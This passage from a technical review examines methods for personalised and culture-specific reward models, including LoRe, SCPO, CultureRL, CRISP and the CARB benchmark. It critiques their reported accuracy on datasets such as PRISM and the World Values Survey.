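| VPL | Encoder and reward model | Comparisons for the encoder to read, with no fitting |
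| GPO | Transformer that reads past choices | Comparisons to read, with no fitting |
| Shared adapters | Network and half of each adapter | Enough comparisons to train the other half |
| Sparse experts | Network and experts | About 5 to 50 comparisons, to adjust the router |

### Tests with simulated preferences

These methods predict the choices of simulated people very well. Bose and colleagues used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models have scored eight answers to each prompt. Each simulated person's preferences are a random mixture of those ten models' scores. They trained on 1,000 people with 45 comparisons each, then adapted to 1,000 new people with nine each. When most people closely followed one of the ten models, LoRe predicted 93.8% of choices and a single shared reward model predicted 86.4%. When people were more alike, the figures were 96.0% and 93.2%. This is the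 best possible case for LoRe, because the simulated preferences follow its formula exactly.

Barreto and colleagues built their simulated raters from 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length and number of adverbs, each of which a rater either liked or disliked. They trained on 60,829 examples from UltraFeedback and tested on 500 new raters. With ten comparisons from each newcomer, a reward-feature model with 32 scores predicted about 70% of choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, which read the same ten comparisons in their prompt, did no better than chance. (Both are now old models.)

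Fine-tuning the last layer of an ordinary reward model for each new person did not improve on the unmodified model. Barreto and colleagues conclude that a model trained without data on who made each choice doesn't learn the features on which people differ. Ten comparisons may also have been too few to retrain a full layer.

Wang, Mu and colleagues tested adaptation on pairs of answers whose ranking reverses depending on what the user wants, such as humour or scientific rigour. With 50 examples for each of seven of these preferences, sparse experts improved by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the same architecture with ordinary training improved by 9.6 points to 53.5%. Five examples were enough for a gain of 14 points. On PersonalLLM's simulated people, the gain was only 2.5 points.

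The experts mostly specialised by type of task. One handled competition mathematics, another summaries, and another requests for harmful or sexual content. This is a drawback for cultural alignment, because a developer would want experts that reflect different values, and general preference data apparently doesn't produce them by itself.

### Tests with real people

The gains are much smaller on real choices. In one common test, people choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. Bose and colleagues trained on 20 annotators with 100 comparisons each and adapted to 20 others with 50 each. LoRe predicted 65.6% of choices, against 60.0% for a single model. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *One Adapts to Any* and got 68.3% for LoRe and 67.8% for the single model. LoRe's lead fell from 5.6 percentage points to 0.5 because the single model's accuracy rose much more than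 LoRe's.

Liu, Wang and colleagues used the five busiest annotators from the same dataset, with 5,373 comparisons each. Their shared adapters reached 74.65% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 73.25% for the best competing method. With the older GPT-J, the figures were 66.93% and 66.13%. A culture with thousands of comparisons would be more like these annotators than like a newcomer with ten, so adapters may realistically offer a gain of about one point.

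PRISM is the most relevant dataset because it covers many countries. Both teams split nearly 1,300 participants into two halves, trained on one half and adapted to the other, and repeated this 20 times. The table gives average accuracy over both halves.

| Method | Bose and colleagues | Cai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General reward model, no PRISM data | 58.0% | 59.5% |
| One reward model for everybody | 62.5% | 64.4% |
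| VPL | 61.4% | 64.3% |
| PAL | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| GPO | not tested | 64.2% |
| LoRe | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| Meta reward modelling | not tested | 65.3% |

LoRe reportedly beat the single model by 8.5 points, but it trailed by 1.4 points when Cai and colleagues ran it. They were promoting a competing method and had less reason to tune LoRe carefully. But the original result is also hard to believe, because an average of fewer than four examples per newcomer supposedly raised accuracy from 61% to 71%. Until someone else reproduces that result, 71% shouldn't be treated as the accuracy to expect from sharing scores.

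Meta reward modelling, Cai and colleagues' own method, also uses shared scores. It learns starting weights that need only one small adjustment to suit most people, and its training emphasizes people whose choices it predicts badly. It beats the single model by 0.9 points, or by 0.5 with the older pretrained reward model that most of the competing methods used. Using a larger network helped more. Raj found that a pooled model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 0.5 billion by about three points on PRISM.

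Sharing still seems better than training separately on each person's choices. *EXACT* (2026) reports a test that trained a separate adapter for each of ten PRISM participants, who had about 20 comparisons each. Accuracy ranged from 49.6% to 58.9%, depending on the base model.

Cai and colleagues also measured accuracy for the tenth of people whom each method served worst. On PRISM it fell below 50%, which they take as a sign that existing methods neglect people with unusual preferences. But luck could explain these figures, because each participant made only about 20 comparisons, which left about ten for testing after an even split. The last column shows what would happen if the model predicted everyone's choices with exactly 65% accuracy.

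| Participants | Measured, meta reward modelling | Expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 37.9% | 37.4% |
| Worst 20% | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| Worst 50% | 52.8% | 52.8% |

The match is nearly perfect, so the measurements give no evidence that the model serves some participants worse than others. Such differences could still exist, but ten choices per person are too few to show them. Pooling choices by country would give a much more reliable figure, but none of these experiments did that.

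### Values that the shared scores miss

Reweighting the shared scores can't account for a value that none of them measures. Suppose two condolence messages are equally kind and well written, but only one mentions God. If no score responds to religious language, both messages get the same scores, and so the same reward under any weights. The model then predicts that devout and secular groups will both split evenly between the two messages.

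LoRe's weights cannot be negative, so if every shared score ranks one answer above another, LoRe must predict that same ranking for every group. The weights also add up to 1, which limits how strong a predicted preference can be. In the example about the job abroad, the predicted probability of choosing answer A cannot exceed 82% for any group, which is the probability when all the weight is on family duty.

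Small groups have little influence over which scores the network learns. Suppose there is room for one more score. A score for ritual purity would cut the loss by 0.30 for the 2% of people who care about it, which lowers the average loss by 0.006. A score for slightly better formatting would cut the loss by 0.01 for the other 98%, which lowers the average by 0.0098. Training to minimize average loss would therefore favor the formatting score. Even if a minority has its own weights, the network may not have learned any scores that measure what that minority cares about.

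Weighting each culture equally in the training loss would help. Adding hand-designed scores would also help, and Barreto and colleagues note that this is easy in their model. Adapters can express more than reweighted scores can, but Liu, Wang and colleagues' error bound still contains a term for preferences outside the shared structure, and more data doesn't remove it. Prioritizing people whose preferences were poorly predicted did little in Cai and colleagues' experiments. It raised accuracy for PRISM's worst-predicted tenth from 37.5% to 37.9%, well within the variation between runs.

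It also matters how many people speak for a culture. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. Apart from constants and a smaller term, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}$$

for $m$ people with $n$ comparisons each, where $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies among one person's choices and $V_{\text{between}}$ how much it varies from person to person. Suppose the first is 0.9 and the second 0.1. Then 1,000 comparisons from ten people leave a gap about 3.3 times as large as one comparison from each of 1,000 people. A single comparison is no use for fitting a person's own weights, but a developer who wants only one list of weights for a country should prefer many annotators to a few busy ones.

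### Serving many groups without a policy for each

A reward model for each group helps users only if it changes the answers they get. The obvious way to do this is to train a separate policy for each group. Most of the alternatives move work from training to when a user asks a question.

#### Choosing the best of several answers

In best-of-N selection, the policy writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward under the user's weights. The method needs no further training, so new weights take effect at once. If the reward model is as large as the policy, writing and scoring 16 answers takes 32 times as many operations as writing one. The user doesn't have to wait 32 times as long, because the policy can write the answers in parallel.

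Barreto and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 40 answers to each prompt. Simulated users preferred the answers picked by a reward-feature model fitted on 30 comparisons to those picked by an ordinary reward model, and this advantage grew with the number of answers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) reports less encouraging results. It used recommendation data to compare ways of choosing among 64 answers, and measured how closely the wording of the chosen answer matched a reference text. LoRe, PAL and a similar method called PReF all did worse than the paper's own ranker, which used a profile of each user and needed no preference labels.

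Best-of-N can only choose among answers the policy generates. If 4% of a model's answers are traditional, as in the earlier estimate, 16 independent answers include a traditional one 48% of the time, and 64 answers still include none 7% of the time. A developer should prompt for diverse answers, as Zhang, Milli and colleagues did, before paying for a larger $N$.

#### Steering each word

Reward-guided generation applies the reward model while the policy is still writing. At each step, the policy proposes several possible next tokens, the reward model scores the text with each one added, and the system makes the high-scoring tokens more likely. With ten candidates per step and a reward model as large as the policy, this takes about 11 times as many operations as ordinary generation, provided the reward model can reuse its calculations for the earlier text. The delay is harder to avoid than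 with best-of-N because the system has to score the candidates before choosing each token. Ordinary reward models also learn from finished answers and may misjudge unfinished ones, so a developer may need to train one that predicts how an unfinished answer will turn out.

#### Combining a few trained policies

A developer can instead train one policy for each shared score and combine them for each user. With three scores, that means three policies however many cultures there are. The formula for the best policy shows why this can work. For score $b$ alone it gives $\pi_b \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{R_b/\beta}$, and because the weights add up to 1,

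$$\prod_{b} \pi_b(y \mid x)^{w_{u,b}} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\sum_b w_{u,b} R_b(x,y)/\beta}$$

The right side is exactly the best policy for group $u$. This result holds for whole answers, but a real system has to combine the policies' probabilities one token at a time, which is an approximation. All three policies must also run for every token, so generating an answer takes three times the computation and memory.

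Weight merging, the method behind rewarded soups, avoids this by averaging the policies' parameters, $\theta_u = \sum_b w_{u,b}\,\theta_b$, and running the result as a single model. Generating an answer then takes no more compute than usual. But the formula doesn't guarantee that the averaged parameters behave like the best policy for the averaged rewards, so a developer has to test each mixture.

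Bose and colleagues point out that earlier work on combining policies assumed developers already knew the reward functions and each user's weights. LoRe could supply both, but the main experiments measure only how well it predicts choices, not whether people prefer the resulting answers.

| Method | Policies to train | Operations per answer, compared with one ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| One policy per group | One per group | 1 |
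| Best of 16 | None | 32 |
| Reward-guided generation, 10 candidates | None | about 11 |
| Combining probabilities, 3 scores | 3 | 3 |
| Merging parameters, 3 scores | 3 | 1, after merging |

Merging is attractive for a fixed list of countries because the developer can merge once per country, then store the results or rebuild them when needed. Best-of-N makes more sense for a group that has just supplied its first comparisons, since the group's weights will keep changing and the developer may not yet want to build a model from them.

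## Building rewards for particular countries from little data

A developer who wants a reward model for one country usually has little data from it. PRISM, for example, probably has about 700 comparisons for training a Mexican reward model. The developer can start from a general reward model and adjust it with those few comparisons, or collect no comparisons and reward answers that agree with how people in the country answered an opinion survey.

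### Adjusting a general reward model

Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization (SCPO), by Oh and colleagues, adjusts a general reward model by concentrating on comparisons that the model ranks differently from a country's annotators. Many of the annotators' preferences are shared by everybody, such as preferring an answer that addresses the question, and the general model has already learned these.

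Let $y_c$ be the answer the annotator chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $r_{\text{glo}}$ the general model's reward. The general model gives the annotator's choice a probability of

$$p_{\text{glo}} = \sigma\big(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_c) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_r)\big)$$

The filter keeps a comparison only if $p_{\text{glo}}$ is below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, it keeps exactly those comparisons where the general model would have picked the other answer. Each remaining comparison then counts in the Bradley-Terry loss with the weight

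$$W = \min\Big(e^{(r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_c) - r_{\text{glo}}(x,y_r))/t},\; 1\Big)$$

where a larger temperature $t$ makes the weights more equal. Strong disagreement with the general model gives a low weight. (The paper's written definition calls a comparison divergent when $p_{\text{glo}}$ is high, which is backwards, since a high value means that the general model agrees with the annotator. The formulas are the reliable guide.)

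One South African participant asked how many countries use the death penalty and preferred an answer that gave the figure 53 to one that began by saying a precise number was difficult to provide. The general model scored these answers −0.06 and 1.02, so $p_{\text{glo}} = \sigma(-1.08) = 0.25$ and the filter keeps the comparison. With $t = 1$, its weight is $e^{-1.08} = 0.34$. A Canadian participant who asked about learning Japanese late in life chose an answer that the general model scored −1.5 over one that it scored 4.75. That comparison also passes the filter, but its weight is only 0.002.

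When training starts, the new model is still a copy of the general one, and ordinary training pushes the two rewards in a comparison apart with a strength of $1 - p_{\text{glo}}$. The weight changes this to $p_{\text{glo}}$ wherever the country and the general model disagree. The strength falls from 0.75 to 0.25 for the death penalty comparison, and from 0.998 to 0.002 for the Japanese one. SCPO therefore learns most from pairs between which the general model is almost indifferent, and very little from a country's most unusual choices.

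### Accuracy in seven countries

Oh and colleagues tested SCPO on PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, holding out 15% of the people in each country. They started from two general reward models, a small model from the OpenAssistant project and the 8-billion-parameter model from Tülu 3. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices that each version predicted, averaged over the countries.

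| Training on the country's comparisons | Small model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.55 | 62.55 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.12 | 62.86 |
| Filter only | 46.87 | 39.11 |
| Weights only | 61.13 | 63.01 |
| Filter and weights | 62.72 | 61.36 |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.42 | 61.79 |

For the small model, tuned SCPO added 1.3 points to the gain from ordinary fine-tuning. The larger model hardly benefited from any of the methods, and filtering made it worse. Even without data from the seven countries, the larger model did better than the small model after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer with a few hundred comparisons might therefore gain as much from a better general model as from a more sophisticated method for using them.

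Filtering without weights did worse than chance because the model trained only on comparisons it had got wrong, which taught it to reverse its judgements. The small model then predicted 63% of the choices on which participants disagreed with the general model. The averages imply that its accuracy on the other choices fell from 100% to about 35%.

The 1.3-point gain from tuned SCPO is small compared with the uncertainty. A country with 25 participants has about four people in its test set. The percentages for Mexico are consistent with a test set of about 122 comparisons, so its gain of 2.5 points over ordinary fine-tuning amounts to three comparisons. Apparently identical settings score 62.72 in the main results but 60.98 in a separate test of different thresholds. Oh and colleagues also seem to have picked the tuned settings, $\tau = 0.7$ and $t = 1.1$, by their results on the test data,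 which would inflate the final score.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the filter is useful. The researchers replaced it with a random selection of the same number of comparisons and kept the weights. The small model's average accuracy was 60.26% with random selection and 63.73% with the filter, which did better in six of the seven countries. At the threshold they used, $\tau = 0.7$, the general model mildly agreed with the annotators on about 30% of the comparisons that the filter kept. Stricter filters did worse, and keeping only the 11% with the strongest disagreement reduced accuracy to 45.55%.

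#### The "280%" figure

Oh and colleagues describe SCPO as up to 280% more data-efficient than fine-tuning on the full dataset. This figure is the size of the full dataset divided by the size of the part the filter keeps, so "2.8 times" would be more accurate than "280% more". It applies to the 8-billion-parameter model, for which the filter kept about a third of the data. That model scored lower after training on the filtered data than with no adaptation. For the small model, the best threshold kept 58% of the data, a ratio of 1.7.

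Neither ratio reduces the cost of human labels, because the filter needs the annotators' judgment of a pair to determine whether they disagree with the general model. Filtering saves only computing. Scoring the whole dataset and training once on 36% of it takes about 30% less computing than training on all of it, which saves a few cents for a dataset of this size.

### Whether the weights discard what is distinctive

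Suppose people in one country strongly prefer a condolence message that mentions God, and the general model strongly prefers a secular one. If the general model's rewards for the two messages differ by 5, SCPO gives this comparison a weight of 0.007. The method would teach the model the country's mild disagreements with the general model and leave out the strong ones, which its people would notice first.

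Oh and colleagues defend the weights by arguing that the more a choice conflicts with the general model, the more likely it is to be a mistake. Some of their extreme examples support this, such as an answer about cheesecake that trails off into computer code and a rambling, foul-mouthed reply about Christmas. Another example describes the National Party, presumably New Zealand's, as a party for white middle-aged people. The researchers class this as an unwarranted opinion, but choosing it could equally reflect what someone thinks of their country's politics.

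The results suggest that neither method learns much of what sets a country apart. On the comparisons where participants disagreed with the general model, ordinary fine-tuning predicted 27.4% of their choices and tuned SCPO predicted 28.7%, siding with the general model on the rest. Even a perfect model wouldn't reach 100%, since many of these choices are presumably careless or personal. New Zealand had its best result with $t = 4$, which makes the weights much more equal, but the average over all seven countries fell to 60.57% at that setting.

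Having more people judge each item would be a better way than another formula to tell whether a disagreement with the general model is a mistake. If eight out of ten Chileans make the same choice against the model, that choice is unlikely to be a mistake and should count fully. The shared prompts in Community Alignment could provide this evidence, but PRISM can't.

#### The test on survey questions

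SCPO did much better in a second test, on GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions with each country's answers. The reward model scored every answer option, and Oh and colleagues compared the scores with the shares of people who picked each option. Similarity averaged 89.7% for SCPO, 83.0% for the unadapted model and 83.3% for group preference optimisation.

This average covers only four countries. The dataset has no answers from South Africa, and the researchers left out New Zealand and Israel because ordinary fine-tuning had beaten SCPO there in the first test. For Israel, that is true only of the untuned versions. Tuned SCPO scored 67.84%, against 65.96% for ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing countries where SCPO had already done well makes it look better than it would in a country picked at random.

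The comparison also lacks a model with ordinary fine-tuning, so the gain may not come from the filter or the weights. Chile, Mexico and Canada each gained about nine points, while Australia lost a fraction of a point. Gains this similar may mean that training changed the size of the rewards rather than their order, because smaller gaps between rewards produce more even shares.

### Turning a survey into a reward

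Survey answers avoid some of PRISM's problems, because the samples are much larger and respondents didn't have to write to a chatbot in English. The latest completed round of the World Values Survey had 3,036 participants in China and 1,528 in Germany, according to *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026). A developer can use these answers for any country in the survey without paying for new labels.

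Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, convert the survey into a reward as follows:

1. They keep the questions on which the prevailing answer differs between countries, and GPT-4o picks out those closely tied to themes such as gender roles and family obligations. This leaves 62 questions.
2. They summarise each question as a short concept and sort the concepts into eight clusters by meaning, such as religion, gender roles and work ethics.
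3. For each country, they turn the commonest answer to each question into a statement, or norm. One of Turkey's is that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. One of Iraq's is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.
4. During training, they match each question with the nearest cluster and discard questions that are far from all of them. The policy writes several answers, and GPT-4o-mini compares each one with the country's norms in that cluster. An answer scores +1 if it supports at least one norm and −1 if it contradicts any, even if it supports others. An unrelated or evasive answer scores 0.
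5. GRPO updates the policy using these scores.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a Turkish user's question about work, and they score +1, +1, 0 and −1. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83, so GRPO adjusts the answers' probabilities in proportion to +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The evasive answer, which scored 0, also becomes less likely because its score is below average. Over many batches, this teaches the policy to state the country's prevailing view instead of staying neutral.

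Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, on two 80 GB GPUs. They covered Argentina, Bangladesh, Brazil, China, Germany, Iraq, South Korea, Turkey and the United States, with 500 questions per country. Unlike in MaxMin-RLHF, adding countries doesn't increase the computation needed to score an answer, because the judge compares each answer with only one country's norms.

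### Nine models or one

Zhao and colleagues trained one model for each of nine countries, then a joint model on all nine countries' questions. They compared the separate and joint models with prompting and supervised fine-tuning on three benchmarks. The first, survey fit, measures how closely the model's answers to the World Values Survey match the country's, where 100 is a perfect match. The second uses a questionnaire based on the work of the social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who scored countries on six cultural dimensions, and measures the model's distance from those scores. The third asks the model to detect offensive language, hate speech and similar content in the countries' languages. The figures below average the published results for the nine countries.

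| Method | Survey fit (higher is better) | Distance from Hofstede's scores (lower is better) | Content moderation, F1 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Survey statements in the prompt | 75.1 | 269 | 31.6 |
| Learned prompt | 74.6 | 183 | 40.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, nine models | 75.9 | 164 | 42.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one model | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
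| CultureRL, nine models | 79.5 | 120 | 48.3 |
| CultureRL, one model | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

The joint model fitted the survey better than the separate models in eight of the nine countries. The exception was Iraq, where the separate model scored 86.35 and the joint one 83.80. A joint policy can serve countries with opposite norms as long as its input specifies which country the answer is for. With a joint model, a developer stores one 6 GB model instead of nine, but training takes about the same amount of computing.

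The comparison doesn't show that a model learns about one country from another country's answers, because the joint model trained on nine times as many examples as each separate model. Joint training improved survey fit by 3.6 points for supervised fine-tuning and 3.2 points for CultureRL, so the benefit may simply come from more training on this kind of question. A joint model trained on about 56 questions per country would be a fairer comparison with a separate model trained on 500.

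On the other benchmarks, joint training had no clear advantage. The separate models were closer to Hofstede's scores in five of the nine countries and better at content moderation in seven. The joint model's average moderation score was comparable only because it scored 61.9 in China, where the separate model scored 48.6.

This helps to explain an apparent contradiction with *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024), the source of CultureRL's training questions. Li and colleagues reworded 50 items from the World Values Survey into many training examples and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on them. Their separate models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, while one joint model beat it by just over 4%. They suspected that data from different cultures had become entangled. But they tested mostly on content moderation, where separate models also did better in most countries in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.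 The better approach seems to depend more on the benchmark than on the training method.

### Reasons to doubt the survey result

#### One survey for training and testing

The norms in CultureRL's reward, the questions it trains on and its main benchmark all come from the World Values Survey. Higher survey fit shows that training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence that the model suits the country in other ways. CultureLLM, the supervised fine-tuning method, also used the survey, so comparing CultureRL with it is fairer than comparing CultureRL with the untrained model, though CultureRL's reward drew on 62 survey questions and CultureLLM's data on 50.

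Survey fit also depends on how researchers ask the questions. Libovický tested small models on 143 questions from the same survey. When a Mistral model reasoned before answering and many answers were sampled, its mean squared difference from Americans' average answers was 0.022, about as small as the differences between Western countries. When only the model's most probable answer was used, the difference was 0.188, larger than that between the United States and Iran. In the version with the best fit, answers to different questions were also related in ways not seen in any human population. Compared with the variation from how the questions are asked, a difference of 3 points between separate and joint training is small.

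The Hofstede questionnaire is more independent, and the average distance halved to 118, which is still poor. Hofstede's published scores mostly lie between 0 and 100, so a model that scored 50 on all six dimensions would be at most $\sqrt{6} \times 50 = 122$ away from any country in that range.

The gains in content moderation may have little to do with culture. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, fine-tuned separate adapters for ten cultures on CultureLLM's data. With a Llama model, a culture's own adapter was often not the best one on its test, and every adapter improved the results for Spanish. Training also cut the share of invalid responses from 21% to 11%, so the models partly learned to answer in the right format. CultureRL could have a similar effect because it penalises evasive answers. Scoring the Iraqi model on Turkey's tests, and the Turkish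 model on Iraq's, would show how much of the gain is specific to each country.

#### The commonest answer as the norm

If 55% of a country's people agree with a statement and 45% disagree, CultureRL treats agreement as the norm and penalises the view of nearly half the population. A policy that fully maximised this reward would always agree, and its survey fit on that question would be about 73 (using base-2 logarithms). A policy that agreed half the time would score 99.8. Whenever a country is divided, therefore, the policy that maximises the reward is not the one that scores best on the benchmark, and most disagreement may well be within countries.

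One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows the problem. A PRISM participant asked whether someone who had cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The Iraqi CultureRL model answered yes, citing Iraqi values, while the fine-tuned model acknowledged the conflict and listed considerations. Zhao and colleagues prefer the first answer because it reflects the country's norm. An Iraqi who has broken with their family may well prefer the second, and wouldn't be mistaken to do so just because it departs from that norm.

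A reward can use the whole distribution of answers instead. *ACE-Align* (2026) describes one for GRPO, which it uses as a baseline. Apart from a small constant and a limit on its size, the reward for answer $y$ is

$$\log p_{\text{survey}}(y \mid x) - \log q_{\text{batch}}(y \mid x)$$

where $p_{\text{survey}}$ is the share of people who gave that answer and $q_{\text{batch}}$ is its share of the policy's current batch. If the country splits 55–45 and the policy agrees 90% of the time, agreeing earns −0.49 and disagreeing earns +1.50. The policy then disagrees more often until the shares match and both rewards are zero. Simply rewarding each answer by its popularity would not do this, because the policy would still earn most by always giving the commonest answer.

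#### The judge

Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4o-mini's verdicts by labelling 101 answers by hand, all against Chinese norms. The judge matched their labels on 81% of the answers, so roughly one reward in five was wrong. Cohen's kappa was 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. With so few answers, the true accuracy could plausibly be from the low 70s to the high 80s percent.

An AI judge's accuracy on Chinese norms may not carry over to Iraq or Bangladesh. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared five AI judges with people from five African communities who rated AI-generated stories. The judges' scores had a correlation with the human ratings of 0.82 to 0.89 for the Luo community, but only 0.26 to 0.40 for the AmaXhosa. For Xichangana stories, the judges' scores were 35 to 45 points too high. A developer therefore needs to check the judge separately for each culture, which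 requires some of the human labelling that the survey was supposed to replace.

GPT-4o-mini was also by far the furthest towards self-expression of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad placed on the Inglehart-Welzel map. CultureRL gives the judge written norms to apply, so its own position matters less than it would if it chose the answers it preferred. That position could still bias its judgment when an answer only hints at a value.

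The scoring rule favours short, firm answers, because each added point is another chance to contradict a norm. If each of five points had a 10% chance of counting as a contradiction, 41% of such answers would score −1. Zhao and colleagues report that CultureRL's answers are typically shorter and more decisive than those of the fine-tuned models. When GPT-4o compared the two on 100 questions from PRISM, it rated CultureRL's answers better in most of the nine countries, but it used the same survey norms as the reward.

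### Written norms instead of survey answers

The World Values Survey contains little about everyday manners, such as when to open a present. Adilazuarda and colleagues found that adding scenarios from NormAd, a collection of social norms, made the adapters for different cultures more distinct. For a Llama model, their measure of how well each adapter suited its own culture rose from 0.76 to 0.89, where 1 means that every culture's own adapter suited it best. For Gemma and Qwen, it rose by only 0.02.

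In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on norms of this kind. They collected 1,629 norms from NormAd and two other datasets and used language models to turn them into 4,192 everyday situations in 19 cultures. Several models wrote answers, an AI evaluator scored them from 1 to 5, and each pair of answers with different scores became a comparison. The reward model takes the culture as an input, so one network with 4 billion parameters covers all 19.

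In one test case, a departing employee in Germany receives a gift from colleagues, and the norm is to open it in front of them. General reward models preferred an answer that advised thanking everyone warmly and opening the gift later, while CRISP's reward models preferred the answer that followed the norm. Evidently, a reward model that hasn't learned the custom can favor a wrong answer because it sounds polite.

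On Yuan and colleagues' own benchmark, CRISP's reward model chose better answers than general reward models with up to 70 billion parameters. The evaluation there resembles the way they made the training data, so CultureForest, a benchmark from other work, is a better test. On CultureForest, using CRISP's model to choose the best of 16 answers raised the score from 56.9 to 60.2, while using the 70-billion-parameter model lowered it to 55.4. Training policies with GRPO on CRISP's reward raised one Qwen model's score from 56.2 to 57.6, left a larger one's at 60.1, and raised a weaker model's from 39.9 to 51.8. With a general reward model of the same size as CRISP's, all three got worse, and the two Qwen models lost more than half their scores.

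## Checking the trained model for cultural fit and side effects

A reward model that favours polite but wrong advice about a German farewell gift will train a policy to give that advice. Developers therefore need to test the reward model before reinforcement learning and the policy after it. They should also test the policy on behaviour unrelated to culture, because training on one group's preferences can change that too.

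### The CARB benchmark

Most tests of reward models measure general ability. *M-RewardBench* (2024) is such a test, with questions on chat, safety and reasoning translated into 23 languages. Reward models did significantly worse in other languages than in English. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, found that reward models trained on English preferences beat those trained in the target language by 3 to 4% on a test of this kind. A developer who relied on such a test could choose a reward model trained without any preferences from the culture it was meant to serve.

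Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, built CARB, a benchmark about culture. It covers ten cultures, each identified with a language: Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Vietnamese. Each of its 8,576 sets has a prompt and four answers, one of which is right.

| Domain | Sets | Source of the prompts |
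|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | 2,080 | Two collections of facts about customs |
| Values | 2,496 | World Values Survey |
| Safety | 2,000 | Datasets of toxic text |
| Language | 2,000 | Idioms |

For questions about knowledge and values, a strong language model generated the right answer from a reference text on the culture, and other models generated the wrong answers from material about a different culture. One Chinese question asks which statement about etiquette is true. The right answer is that tipping is demeaning, because a superior does it to an inferior. One wrong answer is that tipping is a common way to show appreciation.

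The best model tested, Qwen3-235B, scored 76.5%, and GPT-4.1 scored 75.9%, while guessing would score 25%. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. The highest score was 85.3% in German and 70.4% in Arabic. Models did best on safety, at around 80%, and worst on values.

Seven of the top ten reward models were generative, but in English the best ordinary model scored 77.5%, against 71.5% for the best generative one. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to English sets in which all four answers are good and differ only slightly, such as polite ways to decline drinks after work.

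#### What counts as the right answer

CARB tests agreement with reference texts more than it tests local preferences. Three students checked a sample of 200 sets per culture, using the source documents and translations. Their agreement was 81% on whether the wrong answers were wrong and 72% on whether the right answers were appropriate. When GPT-4 checked the whole benchmark, it agreed with 65% of the right answers. Some of the best reward models' remaining errors may therefore be errors in the benchmark.

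The values questions are the most doubtful. In one, the model is told to answer as a Japanese person would and rate from 1 to 10 how far it agrees that science and technology are making life healthier, easier and more comfortable. Japan's survey figure is 8, so the right answer agrees with the statement and all three wrong answers disagree. One of the wrong answers includes the concern that people have become dependent on technology and lonelier. Plenty of Japanese people presumably think so, but a reward model that preferred this answer would lose the point.

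#### Predicting the policy's performance

A test of reward models is useful if it predicts which reward model will train the best policy. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO once with each of 17 reward models, and GPT-4o graded the resulting policies on two sets of cultural questions. CARB scores explained more than 60% of the variation in the grades ($r^2$ above 0.6), while M-RewardBench scores explained less than 10%.

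The second figure depends on a single reward model. That model scores 31.04 on M-RewardBench, where guessing would give 50 and the other sixteen models score between 60 and 92. Another model in the table has the same name, so at least one entry is probably a mistake. Recalculating from the published scores without this model raises M-RewardBench's $r^2$ from 0.02 to 0.35 on one set of questions and from 0.04 to 0.23 on the other, while CARB's is about 0.66 on both. CARB is still clearly the better predictor, but the general benchmark has some predictive value too.

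A second experiment used 20 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers. The rank correlation between benchmark scores and results ranged from 0.34 to 0.83 for CARB and from 0.02 to 0.41 for M-RewardBench. This comparison is hard to trust because the two published tables give conflicting results. One Qwen-based reward model, choosing among Gemma's answers to one set of questions, ranked second of the 20 in one table and twelfth in the other.

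The questions in both experiments mostly test cultural knowledge. A high CARB score is therefore decent evidence that a policy trained with the reward model will learn the right customs, but weaker evidence that it will learn what people in a culture want.

### Surface cues

A reward model can pick the right answer for a bad reason, such as the presence of a country's name. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues altered the right answers to 100 questions in each of Arabic, Chinese and Spanish. One original answer describes how Chinese people value collectivism, harmony and family ties.

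| Change | Altered answer | Expected effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the custom | Chinese people value independence and personal space | Large |
| Remove the country's name | People value collectivism and harmony | Small |
| Change the language | The original answer in Spanish | Small |
| Rephrase | The original answer in other Chinese words | Small |

They tested five ordinary and five generative reward models, picked to cover a range of CARB scores. The best ordinary model and the two best generative models reacted mainly to the reversed custom. The other seven reacted more to the surface changes. A policy trained with one of those seven could learn to mention the country's name often instead of learning its customs.

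Some reactions to these changes are reasonable, since someone who asks a question in Chinese has good reason to dislike an answer in Spanish. Zhang and colleagues reply that some users need answers in a language other than the prompt's, but a reward model can't account for that unless the prompt mentions it. Rephrasing is a cleaner control because it changes neither the meaning nor the language.

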